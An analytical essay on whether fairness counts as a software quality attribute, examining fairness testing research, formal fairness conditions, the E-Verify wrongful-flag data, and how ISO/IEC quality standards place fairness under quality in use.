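# Fairness as a Software Quality Attribute: The Case For and Against

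## Software quality, defects and unfair behaviour

Software fairness concerns how programs treat the people they judge or serve. Banks use software to decide who receives a loan, employers use it to sort job applications, and some US courts use it to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Such a program is usually considered unfair when it disadvantages people because of a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that should not count against them.

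Specialists in machine learning, policy and law took up software fairness early, but software engineers mostly stayed away. Brun and Meliou (2018) complained about this in *Software Fairness*, after the first large conference on the subject. They are among the researchers who have argued since 2017 that fairness is a software engineering problem. These researchers consider unfair software defective and think engineers should specify, test and maintain fairness as they do security or reliability. Their argument uses terms from the older study of software quality, and readers need to know those terms to judge it.

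### Quality attributes and requirements

IEEE Computer Society's *What is Software Quality?* defines software quality as the capability of a product "to satisfy stated and implied needs when used under specified conditions". The implied needs matter as much as the stated ones. A firm that orders a payroll program seldom writes down that the program must not crash on payday, but would rightly call it bad if it did. It is less clear whose needs count. A bank orders lending software, for example, but the software also affects the applicants it turns down.

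"Quality" is too broad a term to guide development, so engineers divide it into quality attributes, the properties by which they judge software, such as reliability, security or ease of maintenance. A quality model is an organised list of these attributes with their definitions. Clients and developers use one to agree on requirements and later to evaluate the finished software. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a family of quality models, which separate the quality of the software product from its "quality in use", meaning its effects on people in a particular setting.

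A quality attribute affects a project through requirements. A functional requirement specifies what a system must do, such as show customers their account balance. A non-functional requirement specifies how well the system must do it. For example, a response-time requirement might be that the balance appears within two seconds for 95% of requests, and a security requirement might be that nobody without the customer's password can ever see the balance.

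These two requirements fail in different ways. The response-time requirement applies to a proportion of requests, so a single slow reply does not violate it, and only a large number of requests can show whether the system meets it. A single intruder who reads a balance violates the security requirement, however many others the system has kept out. Both kinds of failure also occur with fairness, which *Software Fairness*, a survey of 164 publications by Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022), likewise treats as a non-functional property.

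### Defects, failures and test oracles

In everyday speech, a "bug" can mean either a flaw in a program or the wrong result it produces. Professional testers distinguish the two, and ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of an international certification board, has a section on errors, defects, failures and root causes. A person makes an error, which leaves a defect in the software, and the defect causes a failure when someone runs the software under the right conditions. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone who earns 30,000 or more, but a programmer types "more than 30,000". The defect exists from then on, but the failure occurs only when someone who earns exactly 30,000 applies and is turned down.

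A test is a deliberate attempt to cause such a failure. The tester picks an input, runs the program and compares the output with the expected output. Finding and fixing the defect behind a failure is separate work. ASTQB's *Chapter 1*, a study text from the American counterpart of the same board, calls this debugging and divides it into reproducing the failure, diagnosing it and fixing the cause.

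A test needs a test oracle, which is whatever the tester uses to decide whether an output is right. It may be a written requirement, a worked answer, an older version that people trust, or an expert's judgement. For the income slip, the oracle is the bank's rule. For response time, a clock and a time limit are enough. The fairness of a refused loan is harder to test because the output is only the word "no". The tester has to compare it with other decisions, and needs a condition for how those decisions should relate to one another.

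### Unfair behaviour in practice

Some unfair behaviour comes from the data a program has learned from. Brun and Meliou repeat an experiment from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) in which Google's translation service turned "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Turkish and then back into English as "She is a nurse. He is a doctor." Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", so the software had to supply a gender when translating back. It supplied the one its training had associated with each job, although no programmer had written a rule that nurses are women.

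The same mechanism can deny people jobs. Amazon built a recruitment tool that favoured male candidates. In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the small number of women among the applicants in the tool's training data.

Software can behave unfairly without machine learning. American employers use E-Verify, an online system, to check that new employees may legally work. The employer enters details such as name, date of birth and Social Security number, and the system compares them with the records of the Social Security Administration (SSA) and, for noncitizens and some naturalised citizens, those of the Department of Homeland Security. It uses no model trained on past decisions. If the records do not match, the system issues a "tentative nonconfirmation". At the time of the figures below,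 a worker who did not contact the right agency within ten federal working days received a final nonconfirmation, and the employer was supposed to dismiss them.

Brun and Meliou write that database errors made E-Verify's rejection rates 30 times higher for naturalised citizens, and 50 times higher for legal temporary workers, than for citizens by birth. They took these multiples from the Migration Policy Institute's *E-Verify* (2011). The institute had calculated them from *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), a study by the research firm Westat for the government. Westat counted workers whom the system first flagged and later confirmed as authorised.

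| Workers eventually confirmed as authorised | Share first flagged in error, April to June 2008 |
|---|---|
| Born in the United States | 0.1% |
| Lawful permanent residents | 1.0% |
| Foreign-born citizens | 3.2% |
| Other noncitizens with permission to work | 5.3% |

"Rejection" is too strong a word for these cases, since every worker in the table eventually resolved the problem. But the count leaves out authorised workers who gave up or never heard that there was a problem, so the true rates of wrongful flags were higher. The multiples are also imprecise, because they divide by a figure rounded to 0.1 percent. Westat put the rate for all foreign-born workers, 2.6 percent, at roughly 20 times the rate for American-born workers, while the rounded figures give 26. Adjusting the multiples of 30 and 50 in the same proportion reduces them to about 25 and 40, which is still a very large inequality.

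Naturalised citizens were flagged in error mainly because SSA's files showed their citizenship only if they had reported it, and the immigration service, USCIS, did not notify SSA automatically. The outdated records in these cases were SSA's, not the Homeland Security records that Brun and Meliou blame. In May 2008 the agencies changed the program to check the naturalisation databases before issuing a notice. The share of foreign-born citizens flagged in error, which had been between 6.2 and 9.9 percent in every quarter since the start of 2006, fell to 3.2 percent that quarter. According to USCIS figures in GAO's *Employment Verification* (2010), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the extra check cut SSA notices to naturalised citizens by about 35 percent in the 2009 fiscal year.

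Other causes were more mundane. Some immigrants wrote their date of birth with the day before the month. Employers mistyped unfamiliar names. People of Hispanic or Arab origin often had several surnames, which offices had recorded in different orders or cut short. In December 2009, USCIS changed the system to recognise European dates and transposed passport and visa numbers, and it counted 1,914 wrongful flags avoided by the following August.

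Even a tentative flag could harm a worker. Of 161 workers who told Westat's interviewers how their employers had reacted, 59 reported some adverse action, most often barring them from working while they contested the flag. One man lost almost seven months of work and put his costs at $6,700. There were too few interviews to estimate a national rate.

E-Verify was still accurate overall. GAO reports that it immediately confirmed 97.4 percent of almost 8.2 million new employees in the 2009 fiscal year, and USCIS has cited a later Westat evaluation as proof that the system is accurate and robust. But an overall rate does not show much about who bears the errors. In the testers' terms, each wrongful flag was a failure, and many resulted from a stale record and a missing lookup. Engineers could add the lookup, but the translation service had no comparable line of code to correct.

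### Four fairness conditions

A difference in treatment is not unfair in itself. Barr and colleagues quote an ISO/IEC report that defines bias neutrally, as "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", and point out that no system can sort cases without some bias in this sense. A lender has to treat solvent and insolvent applicants differently. A tester needs a condition that separates acceptable differences from unfair ones. Researchers have proposed dozens, and most of the argument about fairness as a quality relies on four of them.

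Let G be a loan applicant's group, A or B, and let x be the program's other data on the applicant. The program f computes the decision D = f(G, x), where 1 means a loan and 0 means a refusal. Let Y = 1 for applicants who merit the loan, for example because they would repay it. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that receives a loan.

*Statistical parity* requires that each group receive the favourable outcome at the same rate:

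P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Exact equality between groups is rare in real data, so a usable requirement would allow a margin, perhaps five percentage points. A tester needs only the system's decisions and each person's group to check it.

*Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison among those who merit the outcome, and leaves everyone else out:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

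This requires more information. A bank learns who repays only among the people it lent to, so it must estimate whether those it refused would have repaid.

*Individual fairness* drops the groups and requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand be treated similarly. In the form that Soremekun and colleagues give, the outputs for two similar applicants, (g, x) and (g′, x′), may differ by no more than a threshold τ:

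|f(g, x) − f(g′, x′)| ≤ τ

If f produces a credit score, τ is the largest gap in scores that the lender will tolerate. If f produces only yes or no, any τ below 1 means that both applicants must get the same answer. Defining "similar" is the hard part, because somebody who knows the field has to decide which differences between applicants matter, and how much.

*Causal fairness* requires that a change in the sensitive attribute alone leave the outcome as it was:

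f(A, x) = f(B, x) for every x

Brun and Meliou treat this as a kind of individual fairness in which two people count as similar only if they are identical in everything except the sensitive attribute. Testers can check it easily by running the program twice on the same record with only that attribute changed. But the condition ignores that a person who had grown up in the other group might also have had a different education or income.

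Causal fairness is like the security requirement about account balances, because one pair of records with different outcomes is enough to violate it. Statistical parity is more like response time. A tester has to look at the whole run of decisions, since no single refusal can violate it.

### A loan program

Brun and Meliou explain the difference between these conditions using software that decides on loans. In a version with numbers, a bank has 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Its program lends to everyone whose income is above a fixed threshold, which includes 60 people in group A and 30 in group B.

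The approval rates follow at once:

- Group A: 60 / 100 = 60 percent
- Group B: 30 / 100 = 30 percent

A member of group A is twice as likely to get a loan, a gap of 30 percentage points, so the program fails statistical parity under any reasonable threshold.

The causal test switches the group in each of the 200 records, from A to B or from B to A, and runs the program again. The incomes are unchanged, so the 90 approvals and 110 refusals stay the same and the program passes. It would pass even if only one person in group B earned enough, because it never reads the group. Income here is a proxy, an attribute that is not itself sensitive but is correlated with one that is.

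Equal opportunity cannot be tested until someone decides who merits a loan. If the people above the threshold are exactly those who would repay, the program passes, because it approves all 60 deserving applicants in group A and all 30 in group B. Suppose instead that 20 more people in each group, all below the threshold, would also have repaid. The same code then fails, because it approves 60 of the 80 deserving applicants in group A (75 percent) and 30 of the 50 in group B (60 percent).

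Individual fairness also depends on an outside judgement about which applicants count as similar. The program passes if "similar" means "with the same income", but fails if it means "with nearly the same income", because it treats applicants just above and just below the threshold differently. The same would be true of any cut-off.

The bank could not require every condition to hold, because some of them conflict. The program does exactly what the bank asked, so nobody has made a programming mistake. Brun, Meliou and other software engineering researchers argue that its fairness is still a matter of software quality, as its security would be, and that a program which treats people unfairly has a defect. The quality standards place fairness among the effects of using a system, which depend on the people and the setting as well as the product. Critics from the social sciences argue that fairness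 is not a property of software at all.

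## The case that unfair behaviour is a software defect

Brun and Meliou base their case on a comparison with security and with software quality in general. They argue that engineers must identify and write down a system's fairness requirements, design the system to meet them, check that the finished product does, and keep it fair as the software changes.

For the bank's loan program, eliciting requirements would mean asking the bank whether it wants equal approval rates, equal treatment of applicants who differ only in their group, or something else. The designers would choose which data the program may use. The testers would check its decisions against the condition the bank chose, and the maintainers would repeat that check after every change. Suppose a programmer later adds postcodes to improve the program's decisions. If postcodes in that city are a proxy for race, the change can bring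 back an inequality that the team had removed. Brun and Meliou call this a discrimination regression, because programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work.

They also warn against leaving fairness until the end. They write that experience has shown a finished system is unlikely to be secure or easy to maintain unless its developers worked on these properties throughout. As evidence that the same is true of fairness, they cite biased systems, including the translation service, video captions that are less accurate for women's voices, and face recognition that works less well on women and African Americans. These systems show that bias is common, but not that earlier attention would have prevented it, and one of their own results is a reason to doubt that it would have. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, examined 20 pieces of software,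 12 of which came from work that had set out to avoid discrimination, and found that the techniques meant to remove it often failed. They concluded that a team that designs for fairness still has to test for it.

### Causes other than biased data

Brun and Meliou argue that better machine learning "cannot be the entire solution" to unfair behaviour, because bias comes from vague or incomplete requirements, poor design, implementation bugs and unintended interactions between components, as well as from biased data. Machine learning researchers were already building methods that learn fair models from biased data, but software engineers cannot leave the whole problem to them, because data is only one of the causes.

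Incomplete requirements can lead software to put poorer customers at a disadvantage, as happened with the online prices of Staples, an office supplies retailer. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) recounts the case from *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Staples often offered a discount to customers within about 20 miles of a rival's shop. People on low incomes generally live farther from such shops, so they tended to pay more. The rule was a sensible response to competition. The newspaper called the effect unintended, which suggests that nobody had set a requirement about it or checked for it.

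E-Verify illustrates other causes on the list. Brun and Meliou cite it as a case of faulty data, but it is at least as good an example of interactions between components, because many wrongful flags came from a missing lookup between two agencies' records. E-Verify's trouble with European dates was closer to an ordinary bug.

These cases are better evidence than the citations in *Software Fairness*. Brun and Meliou cite twelve papers, all co-written by Brun, for three causes of unfairness: component interactions, conflicting changes by different developers and the behaviour of self-organising systems. The papers cover subjects such as distributed computing and conflicts between programmers' edits, so they can show that these faults occur in software, but not that the faults have put a group of people at a disadvantage. Brun and Meliou cite a law review article on big data for causes in requirements,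 algorithms and code. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) gives a similar list of causes, including the choice and design of algorithms, human bias, overreliance on AI and poor collaboration within organisations, but a list of reported causes does not show how often each one occurs.

Engineers would have work to do even if nearly all unfair behaviour came from the data. Brun and Meliou report that when researchers constrained one decision-tree learner not to discriminate by gender, it discriminated significantly more by race. A bank that asked only for fairness between men and women would not expect that, and someone has to look for such side effects before the system is used.

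### How the idea spread

The idea of judging software by its fairness long predates this group's work. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, whom Brun and Meliou do not cite, proposed in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) that the quality of systems in use should be judged by freedom from bias as well as by reliability, accuracy and efficiency. They also sorted bias by origin: preexisting bias comes from society, technical bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias from the setting in which people use a system.

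In 2015, Tramèr and colleagues called unfair effects a new kind of bug, which programmers should look for and fix as rigorously as security and privacy bugs. Two years later, Galhotra and colleagues presented a tool that runs a program on records that differ only in a sensitive attribute. The FairWare workshop followed in 2018. Brun, Meliou and Johnson (2018) wrote in *Message from the FairWare 2018 Chairs* that its central goal was research on the engineering side of fairness, to complement existing work in machine learning and theory. The workshop's keynote speakers came from data management, program verification and statistics (FairWare, 2018).

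Early papers mostly compare fairness to software quality, while later ones treat it as part of quality. Galhotra and colleagues call fairness "as important as software quality", and Brun and Meliou call it "analogous" to quality, although they also describe unfair behaviour as a new kind of defect. *Fairway* (Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues, 2020), a paper on reducing bias, states that fairness is part of software quality and that unfair software is poor-quality software. It credits the idea to *Themis* (Angell, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which says only that dealing with discrimination is integral to the whole development cycle. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026), an experiment on how teams prioritise requirements, states as background that fairness is "a critical software quality attribute". Comparing fairness to quality implies only that similar methods might work,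 whereas making it part of quality implies that unfair software is worse software.

Research on the subject has grown quickly. Of the 164 papers surveyed by Soremekun and colleagues, 152 appeared from 2017 onwards. Soremekun and colleagues link the surge to the paper by Galhotra and colleagues, but the link is weak, because a news investigation into racial bias in court software and a White House warning about biased software had both appeared in 2016, and only about a quarter of the surveyed papers appeared at leading software engineering venues.

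Researchers have also worked on some engineering tasks far more than others. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) sorted 95 studies by the stage of development they address, with some studies counted under several stages.

| Stage of development | Studies |
|---|---|
| Planning | 7 |
| Design | 24 |
| Implementation | 46 |
| Testing | 38 |
| Deployment | 7 |
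| Maintenance | 9 |

Most of this literature concerns machine learning. Soremekun and colleagues left out software that does not learn, so they would have excluded a study of E-Verify. Brun and Meliou wanted software engineers involved because bias has many causes. Their call to involve engineers has had more influence than the reason they gave for it.

Chakraborty et al. (2020) mention that colleagues still sometimes asked whether bias was a problem for software engineers at all. They answered that engineering methods can reduce bias, and that whoever maintains a program has to fix the problems its users discover. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue et al. (2025) found that software engineers still generally regarded fairness as an ethical issue, and argued that it is also a quality issue because biased systems perform worse for some groups.

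### The argument step by step

A survey that shares its title with the 2017 paper, *Fairness Testing* (2022), defines a fairness bug as an imperfection that makes a system depart from the "required fairness conditions". By this definition the loan program has no fairness bug until somebody requires fairness of it, and the bank did not. Anyone who calls the program defective has to find the requirement somewhere else. The usual definition of quality offers a place to look, because it counts implied needs as well as stated ones. Brun and Meliou do not spell out the reasoning, but one can reconstruct it like this:

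1. Software is good to the extent that it meets the stated and implied needs of its stakeholders.
2. The people whom a program judges are among its stakeholders.
3. These people need the program not to put them at a disadvantage because of a sensitive attribute.
4. A program that does so fails to meet a need of its stakeholders.
5. The program is therefore of lower quality, and whatever flaw makes it behave this way is a defect.

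Testers count mistakes in a requirements document as defects, along with mistakes in code. The loan program's fault would be in the requirements, because the bank's specification left out something that applicants needed.

Deciding which needs count is harder. An applicant who cannot repay may badly need a loan, and a burglar needs the alarm to fail, but nobody calls software defective for not meeting those needs. The argument works only if equal treatment is one of the needs that should count, and that is a moral or legal judgement. Engineers already accept such judgements from outside, for example when they protect medical records because the law requires it. But the claim that unfair software is defective then depends on a view of what a lender owes its applicants, and it gives someone who rejects that view no new reason to change their mind.

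The argument also does not show that the ordinary methods of quality work will succeed with fairness. Brun and Meliou make this further claim when they write that testing is the main way of ensuring quality and that there is "strong reason to believe" the same should be true of fairness. One can accept either claim without the other. Players judge a computer game by how enjoyable it is, but a tester cannot settle that by comparing outputs with expected outputs. A bank might test its lending program for bias because the law requires it, without thinking the program any better for passing.

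Brun and Meliou themselves list obstacles to formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has some property. Fairness conditions are often probabilistic and often concern many decisions together. Whether a program satisfies them can depend on who applies as well as on the code. Brun and Meliou present these obstacles as research problems, so their confidence in the methods is partly a prediction that research will solve them.

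### Whose needs count

Employers buy hiring software. Job applicants neither choose it nor pay for it, and may not know that it exists. They are stakeholders if the term covers everyone the software affects, but not if it covers only the people who commission, specify or run it.

The early papers mostly use "stakeholder" in the narrow sense. For Galhotra and colleagues, the stakeholder is the person who decides which characteristics to test, and a bank may care only about discrimination among people like its own customers. Brun and Meliou write of stakeholders who specified a fairness requirement and would be unpleasantly surprised by its side effects. In the workshop's proceedings, *FairWare '18* (ACM SIGSOFT, 2018), Aydemir and Dalpiaz propose that engineers record stakeholders' ethical values, and they name developers and users as examples of stakeholders. Chakraborty and colleagues rely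 on a duty to fix what users discover, which has the same gap because the user of hiring software is the recruiter, not the applicant.

The argument holds only in the broad sense of "defect". In the narrow sense, unfair hiring software is defective only if the employer minds the bias, because the software still meets the needs of an employer who is content with biased results.

The broad sense is familiar. A car with bad brakes is a bad car partly because it can hurt pedestrians, who did not buy it. Patients likewise do not choose the software in a hospital's infusion pumps. In both cases, though, regulators and courts give manufacturers a reason to care about people who are not their customers. Commercial pressure alone gives them less reason. A firm whose payroll program crashes will complain or buy another, but a rejected applicant usually sees only their own rejection and cannot switch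 to a different program.

Galhotra and colleagues appeal to commercial pressure, using Amazon's free same-day delivery service as their example. In 2016 Amazon used software to choose which areas would get the service, and the software left out minority neighbourhoods, often while including every neighbourhood around them. Politicians and citizens in Massachusetts, New York and Illinois protested, and Amazon reversed course within days. As Galhotra and colleagues say, Amazon would surely have preferred to find the problem before release. But the people left out were customers or potential customers, and anyone who compared neighbourhoods could see the gaps. Rejected job applicants are not customers of the company that rejected them, and they cannot compare their treatment with that of other applicants.

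The same paper also mentions that a government could set non-discrimination requirements and check software against them before courts have to use it. Fairness would then be a stated need, and nobody would have to settle who counts as a stakeholder.

### The comparison with security

Fairness resembles security in several ways. Both depend on the setting. A program that is safe on an isolated computer may be easy to attack once it is online, and the bank's loan program would satisfy statistical parity in a town where 45 of every 100 applicants in each group earned enough. Both need continual work, because attackers find new methods, the mix of applicants shifts, and a change to code or data can undo earlier work. Both can also conflict with other goals. Brun and Meliou point out that security often makes systems harder to use.

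Late repairs plausibly cost more for unfair behaviour, as for other defects, but the evidence for fairness is thin. Nepomuceno and Petrillo warn that a team that puts fairness off may later have to redesign what users see, retrain its models or overhaul how it manages data. They offer no measurements, and Amazon's reversal, though embarrassing, took only days.

A security hole may do no harm for years if no attacker finds it, while an unfair program does harm in ordinary use without anyone intending it. This makes fairness easier to test in one respect, since testers do not usually have to outwit an intelligent opponent. But the program's owner may also have less reason to look for the flaw. A bank loses money when a thief gets in, so it has a reason to pay people to look for holes. It may lose nothing by refusing loans unfairly, and may even profit. Tramèr and colleagues intend their tool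 for "honest developers" who are willing to find bias in their own programs, and they set aside programs that deliberately conceal it. Security testers usually work for the owner against outsiders, whereas fairness testers may be looking for something the owner wants to hide.

People also agree more about what counts as a security breach than about what counts as unfairness. If a stranger reads a customer's balance, the bank, the customer and the regulator will all call it a breach. Security policies vary, and people argue over whether an employer may read its staff's email, for example. But once a policy is in place, preventing one breach seldom means committing another. Fairness requirements can conflict, as in Brun and Meliou's loan example. When race and income are correlated, a lender that decides by income generally cannot approve applicants of every race at the same rate without treating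 some people with the same income differently because of their race.

Fixing unfair behaviour can also differ from fixing a security hole in who loses. When a bank closes a security hole, the main loser is the thief. But if the bank from the loan example can fund only 90 loans and decides to equalise its approval rates, it would have to approve 45 people in each group, 15 more in group B and 15 fewer in group A. Those 15 people in group A would have their own complaint, because the old program would have given them loans that now go to group B applicants who earn less.

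## The standards' position: fairness as an effect of use

ISO and IEC publish their quality models in a family of standards called SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation). ISO/IEC 25010 covers product quality, ISO/IEC 25019 covers quality in use, and ISO/IEC 25059 adapts both to AI systems. None of the three has a characteristic called fairness. The drafts of 25059 mention it as one item in a note under quality in use. On this view, fairness is a matter of quality, as Brun and Meliou argue, but it is an effect of people using a system.

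### Where the models mention fairness

The current product model, ISO/IEC 25010:2023, has nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. The closest to fairness is inclusivity, a part of interaction capability. It is the capability of a product "to be utilised by people of various backgrounds", which include age, ethnicity, gender and economic situation. This looks like a list of sensitive attributes, but inclusivity covers only who can operate the software, not how the software treats people once they have done so.

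ISO/IEC DIS 25023, a January 2026 draft on measuring product quality, proposes measuring inclusivity as the number of functions that people from a specified language or cultural group can use successfully, divided by the number of functions in the product. Suppose the bank from the loan example puts its application form online with 20 functions, and applicants from every group can use all 20. The form scores 1.0, the best possible result, even though the program behind it approves 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B.

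Functional suitability does not cover the applicants' needs either, because its definition refers to the needs of "intended users", and the intended users of lending software are the bank's staff. Yet the introduction to 25010 counts the affected public, and customers of the businesses that use a product, among the product's stakeholders. ISO and IEC thus accept the broad sense of "stakeholder" that the defect argument depends on, but they do not use it in defining functional suitability.

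The other model, quality in use, covers indirect users, who are affected by software without operating it, as well as direct ones. ISO/IEC 25019:2023 defines quality in use as the extent to which a system satisfies stakeholders' needs in a specified context of use, which includes the users, their goals and tasks, the resources and the social and organisational environment. *ISO/IEC 25019*, a summary by arc42, a project that publishes guides to software architecture, lists three characteristics in the model: beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability. Unfairness in a lending program would probably fall under "freedom from environmental and societal risk", or under compliance if the program broke the law.

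The explicit mention of fairness is in the model for AI systems, which comes from a different subcommittee. The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059 added "societal and ethical risk mitigation" to quality in use, with a note that this includes accountability, fairness, transparency, privacy, respect for the rule of law and several other things. The 2023 edition keeps the heading there and has no clause on fairness in its product model. The text does not support the claim on some vendors' web pages that fairness is one of the standard's characteristics.

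The note suggests that the subcommittee did not consider fairness separately. The note's first items follow the headings of ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022, a report on ethical and societal concerns about AI, in almost the same order. The main difference is that the note omits safety and security. The subcommittee may therefore have placed fairness under quality in use because it came from a list of ethical concerns, not because anyone had compared it with security and found a difference.

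Bundling these concerns also makes the heading hard to apply. The latest draft defines it as the "degree to which a product or system mitigates the potential societal or ethical risks". A system might protect privacy well but treat one group badly, and this definition gives no way to weigh one against the other.

National standards bodies voted on that draft, ISO/IEC DIS 25059:2025, between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. It repeats the 2022 note on fairness word for word, but adds environmental sustainability to the product model as a part of performance efficiency. ISO's page on the standard still listed the second edition as under development in June 2026. By September, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* referred to a final draft that would replace the 2023 edition, and listed six sub-characteristics as additions to the product model, none of which is fairness. The catalogue entry for the European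 version gives July 2027 as the publication date.

### Why the setting matters

The best case for the standards' placement is that the same program can be fair in one setting and unfair in another. ISO/IEC 25019 puts the general point simply: if the context of use changes, so does the effect on stakeholders. For statistical parity, the reason is visible in the arithmetic. The approval rate for group A is

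P(D = 1 | G = A) = Σₓ f(A, x) · P(x | G = A)

where the sum runs over every possible combination x of the applicant's other data. The code determines f(A, x), which is 1 or 0. The other factor is the share of group A's applicants who have the data x, and that depends on who applies. In the loan example 60 percent of group A earn more than the threshold, so the rate is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6. In the town imagined earlier, where 45 percent of each group earn enough, both rates are 0.45. Nobody could work out either result from the code alone. Equal opportunity depends on the applicants in the same way, and also on which of them would repay.

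The code does not determine which outcome is favourable, either. Suppose a charity runs the bank's program on the same 200 people and offers free debt advice to everyone below the threshold. It would make the offer to 40 people in group A and 70 in group B, so group B, which the bank turned away more often, would get more help.

Staff can also change the result after the program has finished. If loan officers reviewed the bank's refusals and approved 30 of the 70 people refused in group B, both groups would have an approval rate of 60 percent. In other offices, staff might widen the gap. With E-Verify, some of the harm came from employers who kept people from working while those people contested a flag, and no test of the matching software would have revealed that.

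These are good reasons to evaluate fairness in use, but they do not show that fairness is only an effect of use, because some fairness conditions do not refer to a population. Causal fairness is a condition on the program alone, so an engineer can read the loan program's code to determine whether it is causally fair in every town. Individual fairness is also a condition on f, once someone decides which applicants count as similar, although that decision depends on what the program is for. Placing fairness under quality in use therefore suits statistical parity and equal opportunity much better than causal fairness.

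### Other qualities that depend on context

Engineers have long treated security and usability as product qualities, although both also depend on context. This is an obvious reply to the standards' position, but the usability example is now out of date. Earlier models listed usability as a product characteristic, but the 2023 revision replaced it with interaction capability, meaning the features of a product that let people operate it. A note in 25010 calls interaction capability a prerequisite for usability, which now belongs to quality in use because it concerns outcomes. Defenders of the standards can point out that ISO and IEC treated usability just as they treat fairness.

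Security is a better example. Its definition in 25010 includes giving people the degree of access to data "appropriate to their types and levels of authorization". Somebody outside the product decides who may see what, and the product is secure insofar as it enforces that decision. Fairness could be defined the same way, as the capability of a product to meet the fairness conditions set for the people it judges. The bank or a legislature would still have to choose the conditions.

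Performance is a closer match for statistical parity. The draft of 25023 warns that measures of performance efficiency fluctuate with the conditions of use, such as the load of data and the frequency of use. ISO and IEC still keep performance in the product model, and engineers handle the fluctuation by fixing the conditions. For example, a response-time requirement might apply when 1,000 customers are online. A bank could similarly fix a reference population and limit the gap in approval rates for applicants like last year's. It would have to repeat the test as its applicants changed, just as engineers have to repeat a load test when traffic grows.

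So dependence on context is not enough reason to leave fairness out of the product model. A defender of the standards could still say that a slow reply is slow whoever receives it, whereas the charity example shows that even which group a program disadvantages can depend on its use. Because of this difference, a product-level fairness requirement would have to name the intended use as well as the population, and a program bought for a different purpose would need a new requirement.

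### How other attributes entered the product model

The list of product characteristics has changed before. The first international model, ISO/IEC 9126 of 1991, had six, which *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) lists as functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability. Security was part of functionality until it became a separate characteristic in ISO/IEC 25010:2011.

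Safety is the more useful precedent, because the standards treated it in 2011 roughly as they treat fairness now. The 2011 product model did not include it, and risks to health and safety appeared only under quality in use. arc42 had complained about the omission before the 2023 edition made safety the ninth product characteristic. The effects on people stayed in the quality-in-use model, as freedom from health risk and freedom from risk to human life. The product model gained properties that engineers can build or check, including fail-safe behaviour, hazard warnings and safe integration with other components.

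Several other concerns now have an entry on both sides. The last three rows of this table come from the draft second edition of 25059, and the others from the 2023 models.

| Concern | Product quality | Quality in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | Interaction capability | Usability |
| Access for people with different needs | Inclusivity; user assistance | Accessibility |
| Safety | Safety | Freedom from health risk; freedom from human life risk |
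| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
| Environment | Environmental sustainability | Environmental risk mitigation |
| Fairness | No entry | An item in the note to societal and ethical risk mitigation |

The draft's entry on environmental sustainability is hard to reconcile with a strict separation between products and their effects. It defines the term as a "state in which the ecosystem and its functions are maintained", and the state of an ecosystem is further removed from a program's code than an approval rate is. The subcommittee presumably accepted the entry because engineers can measure how much energy and hardware a system uses, even though the damage also depends on where the electricity comes from.

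By the same reasoning, fairness could have an entry in the product model if engineers could agree on what the product contributes to it. The draft of 25023 describes appropriate properties of a product as a prerequisite for appropriate behaviour, which is a prerequisite for quality in use. For fairness, the product's contributions might include giving the same answer when only the sensitive attribute changes, reporting results separately for each group, and being about equally accurate for each group on a fixed set of test cases.

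An engineer could measure the last of these today by adapting an existing measure. The draft defines functional accuracy as the share of test cases in which a function is accurate enough, so a program that misclassifies 10 of 100 images scores 0.9. If 80 of the images show people from group A, with 4 errors, and 20 show people from group B, with 6 errors, the program scores 0.95 for group A and 0.70 for group B. The draft allows users to define additional measures of this kind if they explain how the measures relate to the quality model.

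None of these properties would guarantee fair outcomes. The loan program passes the causal test but fails statistical parity, just as a machine with hazard warnings can still injure someone. A lender could present a good score on the product side as proof that its lending was fair, so there is reason to keep an entry under quality in use as well.

The placement matters because engineers use these models as checklists. One stated purpose of 25059 is to let people compare their requirements with its characteristics and see what is missing. A team that works through only the product model will be reminded of energy use but not of fairness, which it will find only if it also works through quality in use and reads the note. A team whose software does not use AI has no reason to open 25059, and E-Verify's developers would have been in that position.

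### Researchers' models and the bias standards

Researchers considered fairness when adapting the quality models before ISO and IEC did. Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, examined how the standards should change to suit machine learning and the European Commission's ethics guidelines. They named fairness and explainability as new kinds of requirement, four years before the first edition of 25059. *Defining Quality Requirements for a Trustworthy AI Wildflower Monitoring Platform* (2023) reviews several earlier lists of qualities for AI systems, one of which was written for testers and includes fairness alongside correctness, robustness and security.

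The wildflower paper also treats an AI product as code, data and model together. This matters for the argument about placement because a bias learned from old hiring records is then part of the product wherever it is used. ISO and IEC take a similar view, since 25010 counts data among a product's components. On that reading, even the outdated citizenship records behind E-Verify's wrongful flags could count as a flaw in the product.

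Other researchers have extended the standards. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024) adds safety and data quality to 25059's product model for safety-critical systems, and *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) describes an early attempt to add ethical considerations to 25010. Anyone who wants fairness in a product model can therefore add it. But each group then ends up with its own list, and a standard is meant to give buyers and suppliers a shared one.

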